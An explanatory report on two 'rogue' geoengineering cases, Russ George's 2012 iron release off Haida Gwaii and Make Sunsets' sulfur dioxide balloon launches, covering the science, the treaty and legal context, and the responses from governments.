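# Rogue geoengineering incidents: the Haida Gwaii iron release and Make Sunsets

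## The two techniques and the rules that applied to them

In the summer of 2012, a village-owned company on Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off Canada's Pacific coast, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate in the ocean to the west. Russ George, an American businessman, directed the work. Ten years later another American, Luke Iseman, released balloons containing sulfur dioxide from Mexico's Baja California peninsula. Make Sunsets, the two-man startup he later co-founded, has since moved its launches to the United States and sells "cooling credits" for them. Scientists had discussed both techniques for years as forms of geoengineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate system to counter global warming. Critics called both acts "rogue". Whether that word is fair depends partly on how the techniques work and partly on which rules applied at the time.

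### Iron in the sea

Ocean iron fertilization is the addition of dissolved iron to seawater to make phytoplankton grow. Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of the ocean food web, need light, nitrogen, phosphorus and a trace of iron. Much of the north Pacific, the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean has plenty of everything except iron, so iron is the limiting nutrient there, and growth stops when it runs out. When a ship adds iron, the algae can multiply within a week or two into a bloom that satellites detect by its chlorophyll.

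The algae take carbon dioxide out of the surface water as they grow, and the water draws more from the air to replace it. The climate benefit depends on where that carbon goes. Small drifting animals graze on the bloom, fish eat the animals, and both breathe out much of the carbon near the surface, where it can soon return to the air. Some of the rest sinks as dead cells and droppings, and bacteria consume a good part of that on the way down. Only carbon that reaches deep water, below roughly 1,000 metres, is likely to stay out of the atmosphere for centuries. Grazing may therefore help a fishing village by feeding its salmon, but for a seller of carbon storage it mostly means lost carbon.

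In 2012, researchers still didn't know how much carbon sinks after iron fertilization. They had run at least nine experiments since 1993, each with about a tonne of iron, according to *Mixing iron into the north Pacific stirs geo-engineering controversy*, published in The Conversation in the weeks after the Haida Gwaii story broke. For a long time, they could confirm that carbon had reached the deep ocean in only two of the experiments, and in far smaller amounts than expected. The best result came from a 2004 experiment in a rotating eddy in the Southern Ocean, where more than half of the measured carbon export sank below 1,000 metres. An eddy holds a fertilized patch together, though, which makes it easier to produce a bloom and track its carbon than in open water.

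Scientists also worried about side effects. A bloom can use up the next scarcest nutrient in the water, rotting algae consume oxygen, and the added iron may favour species that produce nerve toxins. According to The Conversation, experiments had shown at most the loss of other nutrients. This is somewhat reassuring about one-tonne experiments, but less so about much larger releases.

### Sulfur in the stratosphere

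Stratospheric aerosol injection, the main form of solar geoengineering, reduces incoming sunlight without removing carbon dioxide. An aircraft or balloon carries sulfur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up near the poles and about 20 km up in the tropics. Over roughly a month, the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, called sulfate aerosol, which reflect a little sunlight back to space. Winds spread the droplets around the hemisphere within a few months.

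Sulfate lasts longer in the stratosphere because there are no rain clouds there. Near the ground, rain and clouds remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the droplets' lifetime is typically one to two years, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's academy of sciences. About 37 percent of the material is left after one lifetime, and less than 5 percent after three. About a fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 1,000 years, so anyone offsetting it with sulfur has to keep replacing the sulfur. If a large programme stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had masked would come back within a decade or two.

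Volcanoes provide the natural example. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to both the Royal Society and NASA's *Global Effects of Mount Pinatubo* (2001). The Royal Society puts the peak surface cooling at around 0.3°C. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) gives a range of 0.2 to 0.6°C for the following year.

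Pinatubo is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it is a poor guide to what decades of injection would do, because its droplets fell out before the oceans had time to respond fully. Under continuous injection, the droplets would also grow larger, so they would reflect sunlight less efficiently and fall sooner. The Royal Society cites an estimate that 1°C of sustained cooling would take some 1,800 flights a day carrying 15 tonnes each, or nearly 10 million tonnes a year. A balloon with one kilogram of sulfur dioxide carries one part in 15 billion of what Pinatubo emitted.

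A large programme would carry serious physical risks. Sulfate damages the ozone layer and heats the stratosphere, and in climate models, injecting it in only one hemisphere, or only at the equator, can shift tropical rainfall. A country acting alone might well choose such a pattern. A few balloons could not have any of these effects, and the objections to small releases have mostly been about permission and what the releases might lead to.

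### What stood in the way in 2012

Governments had taken up ocean fertilization under two sets of treaties by the time the Haida Gwaii ship sailed.

One was the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country has joined, including Canada and Mexico, though the United States never ratified it. In 2008 its parties asked one another, and urged other governments, to ensure that no ocean fertilization took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global mechanism to control it. They exempted small-scale research in coastal waters, but this was of little use to iron researchers because iron-poor water lies mostly far from shore. ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation opposed to geoengineering, points out that the exempt research also could not be used to generate or sell carbon offsets.

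In 2010 the parties widened the request to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. A footnote provisionally defined geoengineering as technologies that deliberately, and on a large scale, reduce sunlight or increase the uptake of carbon from the atmosphere. This time the exemption covered small-scale studies "in a controlled setting", if researchers needed specific data and had assessed the possible impacts beforehand.

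The 2010 decision, which campaigners call a moratorium, is one only in a loose sense. At the start of the full text, which is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the parties only "invite" governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider guidance. Neither decision was legally binding, and both were addressed to governments, so a company could act against their purpose without breaching either.

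The dumping treaties had more force. The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it, bind their members to control the dumping of waste at sea. Canada belonged to both. Around the time of the release, the Convention had 87 parties and the Protocol 44, according to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties' meetings.

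The treaties' parties took up iron fertilization in 2007, when Planktos, a company George then led, announced that it would fertilize the sea off the Galápagos Islands. The treaties' scientific advisers issued a statement of concern. That November the parties endorsed it, agreed that ocean fertilization fell within their remit, and said that large-scale operations were not justified given what was then known. In October 2008 they resolved that no ocean fertilization should be allowed except "legitimate scientific research", which governments were to assess case by case.

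That resolution's legal weight depends on the definition of dumping. Under both treaties, putting something into the sea for a purpose other than disposal is not dumping, unless it is contrary to the treaties' aims. Iron spread to feed plankton clearly has another purpose, but in the 2008 resolution the parties decided that any fertilization outside legitimate research was contrary to those aims. They repeated the general principle in IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2* (2010) and adopted a procedure for deciding which proposals count as research, with consultation and notification as integral parts.

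The resolutions were not binding, but they recorded how the parties interpreted treaties that were. A state that followed them would have to treat a commercial iron release as dumping, which the treaties required it to control. These rules would apply to the company only through national law, in this case Canada's.

The parties knew the arrangement was weak, and in 2009 they considered eight options for strengthening it, ranging from another statement of concern to a new article in the Protocol. A working group met in Bonn to discuss an Australian draft in the first week of July 2012, at most weeks before the Haida Gwaii expedition. The parties didn't adopt an amendment until October 2013, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering including ocean fertilization to be regulated* (2013).

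### What stood in the way in 2022

Far fewer rules applied to the stratosphere. In October 2025 the Royal Society found no binding international agreement that specifically governs solar geoengineering research or deployment. A 1977 convention on environmental modification prohibits only military or other hostile use, so it does not cover a release intended to be beneficial. General statutes such as the US Clean Air Act might apply to a particular launch, as might a US law that requires reports of weather modification.

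That left the 2010 decision on biodiversity. Its definition plainly covers reflecting sunlight, but a government could argue that a few balloons are neither "large scale" nor a threat to biodiversity. Governments had also done little with the decision. The convention's secretariat asked them in 2013 and again in 2015 what measures they had taken, and the Convention on Biological Diversity lists replies from five: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. In a later decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, part of a UN collection of treaty texts, the parties noted that existing international law "would still form an incomplete basis for global regulation".

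Yet researchers had mostly stayed out of the stratosphere, largely because of public opposition and the reviews that universities and funders set up in response. The best-known example is a Harvard project, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx).

Harvard researchers first proposed the experiment in 2014. The chemist Frank Keutsch led the project, and his research group planned to send a balloon with propellers to about 20 km and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material. The group would first use calcium carbonate, essentially powdered chalk, and possibly sulfate later. The propellers would stir the material into a plume about a kilometre long and 100 metres across, and the balloon would then fly back through it to measure how the particles clumped, reacted and scattered light. Computer models of solar geoengineering depend on those quantities, and the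 team thought the models might be making the technique look better than it was. The team estimated that any sulfate release would be less than an airliner emits in one minute of flight.

The team maintained that none of this violated the biodiversity decision, because such a small release would not affect biodiversity. Harvard still set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, and the researchers promised not to fly without its recommendation.

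They never flew. The first launch, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its steering without releasing any particles. In the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the organisers call it off. They objected because they believed the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences" and because no one had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. In March 2021 the committee recommended a suspension until the team had properly engaged the public. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, dropped the flight "in agreement with Harvard", as The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported.

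Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Keutsch told the news service E&E News by email that it was time to focus on other lines of research in the field, as quoted in Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. Talati (2025), a former member of the committee, judged in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that oversight had come relatively late in the project and that improvising it for each experiment was immensely hard.

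No law stopped SCoPEx. Its opponents had leverage because the researchers were backed by a university, needed a contractor to launch the balloon, and had promised to wait for a committee. Iseman had no such ties and could ignore these constraints. He launched without disclosing his plans or asking anyone's permission, according to MIT Technology Review's *The flawed logic of rushing out extreme climate interventions* (2023).

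Some people in the field also argue that stopping careful researchers makes room for careless ones. Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* quotes Gernot Wagner, a climate economist and former director of Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, making this argument. The dates give it only limited support. Iseman's first launches came a year after the Swedish flight was called off, but two years before Harvard abandoned the experiment. It is also hard to see why a successful Harvard flight would have stopped him, when it might as easily have encouraged him.

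In each case, the question is whether the actor broke a law, ignored a non-binding norm, or used a gap in the rules. In 2012 a law could have applied if the iron release was not legitimate research and Canada chose to treat it as dumping. The company's stated aim of bringing back salmon also makes it less clear whether the biodiversity decisions applied, because the 2010 definition covers only deliberate efforts to take up carbon or reduce sunlight. In 2022 there was a twelve-year-old invitation to governments, issued under a biodiversity convention that the company's home country had never joined.

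## The 2012 iron release off Haida Gwaii

### The village and its company

The Haida Gwaii release was Russ George's second attempt to make a business of ocean fertilization. His earlier company, Planktos, planned to sell carbon credits for blooms off the Galápagos and, later, near the Canary Islands. The US Environmental Protection Agency warned Planktos that spreading iron from a US ship could break US dumping law. Ecuador and Spain kept its ship out of their ports, investors stayed away, and the company gave up in early 2008.

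George then found a partner in Old Massett, a Haida village of about 750 people at the northern end of Haida Gwaii. In 2011 its members voted to lend 2.5 million Canadian dollars of village money, or more than $3,000 per resident, to the new Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation. *Geoengineering at the “Edge of the World”* (Gannon and Hulme, 2018) reports that George presented himself to the village as "the world's leading expert" on iron fertilization, although he had no undergraduate degree. He promised residents that the iron would revive their salmon runs and earn them millions of dollars in carbon credits.

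Gannon spent eight months in British Columbia in 2013 and 2014 and interviewed 44 people about the project. Her work with Hulme helps explain the vote. Around 60 percent of the village was unemployed. Fishing had once supported Old Massett, but permit rules and large commercial fleets had pushed most islanders out of it. The village is low-lying and already had trouble with flooding and drought, and the Canadian government was pulling out of the Kyoto climate treaty. George was offering salmon, which matter greatly in Haida culture, and an income that did not depend on the federal government.

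The salmon promise also had a theory behind it. In August 2008 the Kasatochi volcano in Alaska dropped iron-bearing ash over much of the northeast Pacific, and one of the largest plankton blooms ever observed there began within days. Two years later 34 million sockeye salmon returned to the Fraser River in southern British Columbia. Most of those fish had gone to sea as juveniles in 2008, so some scientists proposed that the bloom had fed them. Others disputed this, and no one had measured a direct effect of the ash on fish.

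The plan to sell carbon credits was even weaker. No market accepted credits from ocean fertilization, and there was no agreed way to verify them. Old Massett probably would not have found a buyer even if the bloom had stored a great deal of carbon.

### The release

In July and August 2012 a chartered black-cod boat, the *Ocean Pearl*, took the iron to an eddy in international waters about 370 km west of the islands. The crew released 90 tonnes of iron sulfate in July. In August they added 10 tonnes of iron oxide and, some days later, another 10 tonnes of each compound, according to CPR Survey's *More animal plankton after iron fertilisation?* (2014), a summary from a long-running plankton monitoring programme. The total was 100 tonnes of sulfate and 20 of oxide, which is why some accounts give 100 tonnes and others 120.

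These weights are for the whole compound, and only about a fifth to a third of iron sulfate is iron, depending on how much water the crystals hold. The ship therefore probably released 20 to 30 tonnes of readily soluble iron. Earlier experiments had used about one tonne each, so the release was about 20 to 30 times larger than anything scientists had tried, rather than the 100 times that the headline weight suggests.

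To measure the effects of the release, the company deployed underwater gliders and drifting floats, took water samples and towed nets for plankton. It published almost none of the results. Years later, the only scientific papers on the release listed on the company's website were a draft conference paper on some glider data and a NASA satellite study of the bloom's size, according to Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization*.

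### Whose project it was

ETC Group exposed the release in October 2012. Its *Case Study* described a commercial firm that had "quietly carried out" the largest geoengineering deployment to date. Its *Estudio de caso* (2013) put the responsibility on George, who was both chief scientist and chairman of the board. The group said he had misled the villagers and violated two international moratoria, namely the biodiversity decisions and the resolution under the dumping treaties. Canada's environment minister called the project "rogue science".

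George replied that the moratoria did not apply to his project. Village leaders said the project was their own. Geoengineering Monitor's *B.C. village's ocean fertilization experiment probed* reproduces a CBC interview in which Ken Rea, Old Massett's chief councillor, said critics had no evidence for "calling it illegal, calling it dumping, calling it rogue". Rea wanted to repeat the project. John Disney, the village's economic development officer, maintained that several federal departments had known about the plan beforehand. How much they knew was still in dispute the following spring, according to the Times Colonist's *Haida readying for second round of iron dumping in ocean*.

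The village voted for the project and paid for it, and its members had reasons of their own beyond George's arguments, so it would be condescending to treat them as dupes. One resident told Gannon that the Haida had always returned salmon bones to the water, and so had "always had ways of fertilising".

Guujaaw, then president of the Haida Nation, said that villagers thought they were voting for a salmon enhancement project, and would have refused if they had known that it might cause harm or that it conflicted with an international convention. George overstated his expertise, and White, a journalist whom Gannon and Hulme cite, reported that the profits were described as "guaranteed". Gannon and Hulme also found that off-islanders who were not Haida had largely designed and carried out the project. George had written most of the company's first website, including his own versions of Haida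 oral histories, which some Haida people saw as appropriation.

Old Massett also could not speak for the Haida as a whole. Skidegate, the other main Haida community on the islands, had no vote. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents both, quickly distanced itself from the project. The Northern View's *More consultation needed on ocean fertilization experiment* stressed that the money had come from the village's band council, not the Council of the Haida Nation. Hereditary and elected Haida leaders said such projects posed "unacceptable risks to the marine environment".

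Gannon and Hulme tried to map the disagreement by asking 26 people to rank 47 statements about ocean fertilization. Most of the answers fell into three groups. Five people, four of them Haida, thought it was morally wrong and an intrusion on the natural order. Seven thought scientists should urgently explore it; five of these were affiliated with the company and two were Haida. Another seven, none of them Haida, thought the ocean was too complex and the risks too great. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, so these numbers don't measure how common each view was among islanders. But they do make it difficult to describe the release as something "the Haida" did, or as something outsiders did to them.

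The biodiversity moratorium decisions were non-binding, so it is too strong to say the release "violated" them. ETC Group had a better case under the dumping treaties, since Canada had not approved the release as legitimate research. The plan to sell carbon credits made it harder to defend the release as research.

### How big the bloom was

Satellites, which estimate chlorophyll from the colour of the sea, almost certainly detected a bloom. Deep Sea News' *Satellite imagery of the rogue Canadian iron dumping experiment* (2012) put chlorophyll in the area 2 to 5 milligrams per cubic metre higher. Batten and Gower (2014), in *Did the iron fertilization near Haida Gwaii in 2012 affect the pelagic...*, report that the bloom showed up strongly in late August and was still detectable by satellite in September.

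The bloom's size is less certain. Press reports in October 2012 gave an area of up to 10,000 square kilometres. By the following year the usual figure was 35,000, as in the news report *Haida Gwaii iron experiment* (2013). Reports usually didn't say when the area was measured or how the bloom was defined. A bloom has no sharp edge, so an analyst picks a chlorophyll level and measures the area above it, and a lower cut-off gives a larger bloom. The bloom also spreads and thins as the water moves, and clouds hide parts of it, so analysts often combine images from several days. A round bloom of 10,000 square kilometres would be about 113 km across, and one of 35,000 about 211 km. A different cut-off or a few weeks of spreading could plausibly account for the difference. Both figures may have been reported in good faith, but neither helps much in estimating how much carbon or fish food the iron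 produced.

It is harder to tell how much of the bloom would have happened without the added iron. One Deep Sea News reader suggested checking how often blooms occur there, and pointed out that a single colour on the map covered everything from 2.5 to 10 milligrams. Oceanographers objected to the location itself, because Haida eddies form near the coast and carry iron-rich water out to sea, which makes them naturally productive. Tracking the patch in an eddy would not show whether the water would have bloomed anyway. McKnight (2012), in *Iron-fertilizing experiment took place in worst possible spot, say scientists*, reported the view that no one could isolate the effect of the added iron in such a place.

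Xiu, Thomas and Chai (2014) made good progress on this question in *Satellite bio-optical and altimeter comparisons of phytoplankton blooms*. They compared the 2012 eddy with other Haida eddies of the previous ten years, using satellite measurements of chlorophyll and of sea-surface height, which shows an eddy's position and strength. The fertilized eddy had the strongest late-summer bloom. It also had the highest chlorophyll ever seen in an eddy more than 400 days old, when the iron from the coast should mostly have run out. In the immediate area, the bloom was about five times as intense as usual and about twice as intense as the one after Kasatochi. The eddy itself was unremarkable, with a typical path and rather weak rotation.

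This comparison with the past has no experimental control, and 2012 could have been unusual in some other way. But the exceptional bloom appeared in an old, weak eddy just after a ship had put 100 tonnes of iron sulfate there, which is good evidence that the iron caused most of the bloom.

### Plankton, carbon and fish

Zooplankton, the small drifting animals that graze on algae, are the first step up the food web. Batten and Gower used samples from the Continuous Plankton Recorder, a device that commercial ships tow along their normal routes. They compared samples taken near the fertilized patch between April and October 2012 with samples from the same region in 2000 to 2011. The 2012 samples contained more copepods (small crustaceans that many fish eat) than average, as one would expect if animals were eating the bloom.

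The samples are valuable because they came from a routine survey independent of the company. But the ships followed trade routes rather than the patch, and copepod numbers vary from year to year for many reasons. The result is consistent with the iron having fed the food web, but does not prove that it did.

Grazing by animals would also weaken the case for selling carbon credits, since much of the carbon that animals eat never sinks. Xiu and colleagues estimated that the release drew down about a tenth as much carbon over the Gulf of Alaska in a year as the Kasatochi ash did, because the bloom was small and short-lived. Their calculations also suggest that the algae may have taken up only a small fraction of the iron. No one has published a measurement of carbon from this bloom sinking into deep water, so there is no evidence that the release stored any. The company's directors later accused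 George of failing to share his methods for verifying how much carbon the bloom had captured.

In the autumn of 2013, pink salmon returned to Alaska and northern British Columbia in record numbers. George credited the iron, and that claim attracted the most attention.

The timing does fit. Almost all pink salmon live for two years, so those that returned in 2013 had gone to sea in the spring of 2012 and could have been feeding in the Gulf of Alaska when the bloom appeared. But odd-year and even-year spawners form separate populations, and in much of this region the odd-year runs are larger. A jump from 2012 to 2013 was therefore expected, and the fair comparison is with 2011 and 2009. The 2013 run was exceptional even by that standard, so the two-year cycle explains only part of the increase.

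The location of the returns is a bigger problem for George's claim. Runs set records along a huge stretch of coast, including in Alaska's Prince William Sound, which is more than 1,000 km from Haida Gwaii and has hatcheries that release hundreds of millions of young pinks a year. Salmon from distant rivers mix in the Gulf of Alaska, so some of these fish may have passed through the bloom. But even at 35,000 square kilometres, the bloom covered only about 2 percent of the Gulf, and only for weeks. Good feeding conditions across the Gulf are a more natural explanation for good runs all around it.

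Nobody can now determine whether the iron release affected salmon, because the company had no comparable patch of unfertilized water as a control and no one tracked which fish fed in the bloom. George's successor at the company said that they had no evidence of a direct link, and Xiu and colleagues also left the effect on salmon uncertain. The 2013 run could not test the original theory, which was about sockeye, because most Fraser sockeye that went to sea in 2012 were not due back until 2014.

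Opponents sometimes reasoned in the same way. Some islanders linked the project to a long closure of the razor clam fishery after an algal toxin built up in the shellfish. This is physically possible, since toxin-producing algae were among the risks scientists had worried about, but like the salmon claim, it rests on one event following another. One Haida matriarch expected people to say that the project had caused the earthquake of October 2012 by upsetting the balance of a realm belonging to supernatural beings. That claim is a moral judgement, which no measurement could test.

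### The investigation and the treaty

Environment Canada, the federal environment department, opened an investigation. In March 2013 its officers obtained warrants to search the company's offices, those of F.A.S. Seafood Producers, and the *Ocean Pearl*. They seized documents, data and samples. The company asked for the scientific material back so that it could prepare a second release that summer.

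The directors also voted to remove George in 2013. They accused him of falsely claiming to have a physics degree and expertise in iron fertilization. By then the company had an obvious interest in blaming him, although Gannon and Hulme's account of his credentials also supports the accusation. Jason McNamee, a director since 2010, stayed on and tried to rebuild the company's reputation with help from what *Haida Gwaii iron experiment* called "some respected scientists".

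The company argued that it had done nothing illegal. It asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set the warrants aside or else declare the alleged offences unenforceable in Canadian law. Justice Peter Voith dismissed the application, leaving the company facing as many as ten charges, according to The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*. The ruling let the investigation continue but did not decide whether the release was illegal.

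No court has ruled on whether Canadian law forbade the release. The investigation had not led to charges by 2018, when the Haida Gwaii Observer reported on Gannon and Hulme's study, and none have been reported since. By then the company had gone inactive without carrying out another release. Gannon and Hulme thought Old Massett was unlikely ever to recover the money it had invested.

The international response was quicker, at least formally. On 18 October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, set out in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013). The iron release probably contributed to the amendment's adoption, but the parties were already working on a draft before the release became public.

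The amendment would require governments to forbid any listed marine geoengineering technique unless they had issued a permit for it. Ocean fertilization is the only technique listed so far, and governments could permit it only as legitimate scientific research, after a formal risk assessment. Researchers would also have to show that no financial gain came directly from the experiment or its outcome. A plan like Old Massett's, to recover the costs by selling carbon credits, would seem to fail that test. However, the parties were still discussing how to interpret the test in 2025, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*.

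The amendment, adopted in 2013, is not yet binding. It takes effect 60 days after two thirds of the Protocol's parties have accepted it, as Marine Technology News reported at the time. The Protocol had 43 parties then, so the amendment would need 29 acceptances even if no country had joined since. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine as of 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Canada is not among them. In October 2025 the parties drew up a work plan to get more countries to ratify the amendment and scheduled their next meeting for October 2026.

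## Make Sunsets' balloons and the response of Mexico and the United States

### The company and its launches

Luke Iseman got the idea from a science fiction novel in which a billionaire shoots reflective particles into the atmosphere. He read about the technique, talked to experts and could not understand why nobody had tried even a small release. In Freethink's *The startup using balloons to cool the planet*, he recalls buying a tank of helium, some sulfur powder and a couple of hundred dollars' worth of balloons on Amazon.

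Iseman launched the first balloons from Baja California Sur in 2022. They carried no trackers, so nobody knows whether they reached the stratosphere. Make Sunsets announced the launches that December on a geoengineering mailing list. Its *Actively Launching* (2022) asked for introductions to companies that wanted cooling credits and to countries willing to host launch sites. Josh Horton, a geoengineering policy researcher, replied by asking for the locations, altitudes and amounts.

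Iseman had been director of hardware at Y Combinator, a startup incubator. His co-founder, Andrew Song, had worked in outreach for a crowdfunding website. By April 2024 they had raised more than $1.2 million from the venture capital firms Boost VC, Pioneer Fund and Draper Associates, and still employed no scientists, according to *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* (Michigan Public, 2024), a report from the US broadcaster NPR.

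Iseman told NPR that the world is too hot, that existing climate efforts have failed, and that he has "an obligation to do what I can to cool the planet". He rejects the "moral hazard" objection that solar geoengineering would give polluters an excuse to keep polluting. He would not wait for emissions to fall first, because he doesn't know when they will. He concedes that it is unfair that he can act when others can't, and that in an ideal world the job would not be left to "dudes with a startup".

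This is a better argument for cooling the planet than for launching his balloons, which are far too small to cool it. Iseman acknowledges that the work is partly a performance. The launches can help only by making a larger, competent programme more likely, and many people in the field fear that they make one less likely.

The company left Mexico in January 2023 and launched three balloons from Reno, Nevada, the next month. Two carried trackers that recorded the flight path but gave no consistent altitude, so the company did not count those balloons towards customers' orders. A friend who was also a customer released the third without a tracker, according to a Verge article reproduced by TechYes.

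Make Sunsets claimed to have "OKs to launch" from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but that claim is disputed. Michigan Public reports that Iseman phones the FAA before each launch to say he is about to release weather balloons. The call only gives notice, and the FAA exempts most light balloons from needing approval anyway, so the agency's silence probably does not amount to consent to the sulfur dioxide. The company's website also used to list the CIA, the FBI and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) among the agencies "aware of our business", which does not mean they gave permission.

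The launches became routine. In April 2025 the company's website listed a total of 147 balloons and 128,000 cooling credits since February 2023, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. *Make Sunsets*, by SRM360, a nonprofit that tracks solar geoengineering, later put the total at more than 160 balloons and 140 kg of sulfur dioxide. By February 2026 the company's own figure was 213 balloons, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). Poulin found that the company had announced launches on its X account as recently as that month.

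Customers have paid for only a small part of this. In an update to subscribers, Make Sunsets (2023) reported that 25 customers had bought 1,087 credits that February for $1,591, or about $1.46 each, against a list price of $10. In May 2025 the company took in $9,414 and spent $40,135, according to Green Prophet, an environmental news site. It had $969,009 in the bank, which it expected to last 20 months.

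At that rate the money would have nearly run out by December 2026. But according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), the company had 13 months of cash left then, so it must have raised more money, sold more credits or cut its spending.

### How much sulfur, and how much cooling

The company's figures imply an average load of almost 0.9 kg per balloon. If that average held across all 213 balloons, they carried about 190 kg in total, roughly one part in 80 million of what Pinatubo put into the stratosphere. In proportion to Pinatubo's cooling, 190 kg would cool the surface by about five billionths of a degree if released all at once, but the company spread its launches over three years.

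Make Sunsets bases its cooling credits on the claim that one gram of sulfur dioxide offsets the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. By that ratio, the 190 kg it launched over three years would offset the warming from 190,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a year. Humanity emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so 190,000 tonnes is about two and a half minutes of those emissions.

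Offsetting one year's carbon dioxide emissions for one year would take 38,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide, or more than 40 million average-sized balloons. The following year, the company would have to launch that many again to keep offsetting the same carbon dioxide, plus another 40 million to offset the new year's emissions.

The company's ratio of one gram to one tonne is probably too generous as well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. The Royal Society estimated that sustaining 1°C of cooling would take nearly 10 million tonnes of material a year, or nearly ten trillion grams. At one tonne per gram, that should offset nearly ten trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 4.5°C of warming, so the company seems to be overstating the cooling several times over. Small releases may cool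 more per gram because their droplets stay smaller, so this rough check doesn't refute the company's claim.

A working tracker can show where a balloon burst and at what altitude, but not how much gas it carried. Iseman told Inside Climate News that the releases happen about 14 to 15 miles (23 to 24 km) up, which is well inside the stratosphere. The totals for gas released are the company's own, and NPR's reporter coughed as sulfur dioxide leaked from a balloon during filling. The company also doesn't measure how the droplets form or how long they last, which Harvard's SCoPEx team had hoped to do for the first minutes of a plume.

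No instrument can detect the cooling, because the global average temperature varies naturally by around a tenth of a degree from year to year. A buyer of a cooling credit can at best get evidence that a balloon reached the right height, and must rely on a calculation for the rest.

### Mexico's announcement

On 13 January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, and its science council, Conacyt, issued a joint press release, *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (Semarnat, 2023), quoted here in an unofficial translation by campaigners against the technology. The two bodies complained that Make Sunsets had launched its balloons "without prior notice and without the consent" of the government and nearby communities, and had neither monitored nor recovered them.

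In this press release, Semarnat mainly promised future action, though news reports often call the release a ban. The ministry said it "will implement a strategy to prohibit these practices" and that the government will stop "any large-scale practice" of solar geoengineering. It cited no Mexican law or decree and set no penalty. It relied on the precautionary principle, on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and on the non-binding 2010 biodiversity decision, which it described as a moratorium still in force. The phrase "large-scale" makes it doubtful that the promised prohibition would have covered a few balloons.

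No legal instrument appears to have followed. More than two years later, SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”* reported that "no further details of that ban have been forthcoming". Poulin writes only that Mexico "announced its intention to ban" deployment. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that Make Sunsets was "already banned in Mexico". Inside Climate News repeated the statement, then withdrew it as false and added that the EPA had corrected itself. However, a copy of the agency's press release stored in March 2026 still contained the error.

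Mexico announced a prohibition on solar geoengineering but appears not to have enacted one. It publishes its federal laws and regulations in an official gazette, and in almost four years nobody seems to have cited one on the subject.

The announcement still led the company to leave Mexico. Five days later, Make Sunsets said it would "cease operations in Mexico (if there were any)", Hiar (2023) reported in *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico*. The parenthesis is odd because Iseman had publicised the launches himself. Within weeks he was launching from Nevada, so Mexico had moved the activity to the United States without ending it.

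Gernot Wagner thought a moratorium on deployment was appropriate as long as research could continue (Temple, 2023, *What Mexico’s planned geoengineering restrictions mean for the future of the field*). Shuchi Talati, the former SCoPEx adviser, saw a "deep need" for international oversight.

### What US agencies could do

One US law clearly covers the balloons. Under the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, anyone who plans to modify the weather in the United States must report to NOAA at least ten days beforehand. The regulations extend this requirement to releasing gases or aerosols to change how much sunlight the Earth absorbs or reflects. But NOAA can only collect the reports and has no power to refuse or limit a launch.

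Iseman says the company files as required. On one form, he entered the project type as "Cooling Earth". In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 78 percent of initial reports to NOAA contained at least one error. It also found that NOAA had no written guidance for reviewing reports and that its forms were not designed for solar geoengineering, according to Hester and Segall's *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (2026).

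In March 2024 the University of Houston law professor Tracy Hester, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder, Talati and others petitioned NOAA to require more information, including about sales of cooling credits and launches by Americans abroad. They also asked for a strategy to regulate future projects. A year later Bookbinder had not heard of any result.

On 14 April 2025, the EPA sent Iseman and Song a letter under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets the agency demand information from anyone who runs a source of emissions or may have relevant knowledge. Tardif (2025), the EPA official who signed it, wrote that the agency was evaluating whether Make Sunsets was "subject to the Clean Air Act" by "adversely impacting air quality". The company had 30 days to answer, and if it didn't, the EPA could order it to comply and fine it. The letter did not require the company to stop launching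 balloons.

The EPA's public statements were harsher than the letter. In the press release, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said that the credits showed "how climate extremism has overtaken common sense" (EPA, 2025). On X, he accused the company of "polluting the air we breathe" and promised immediate action.

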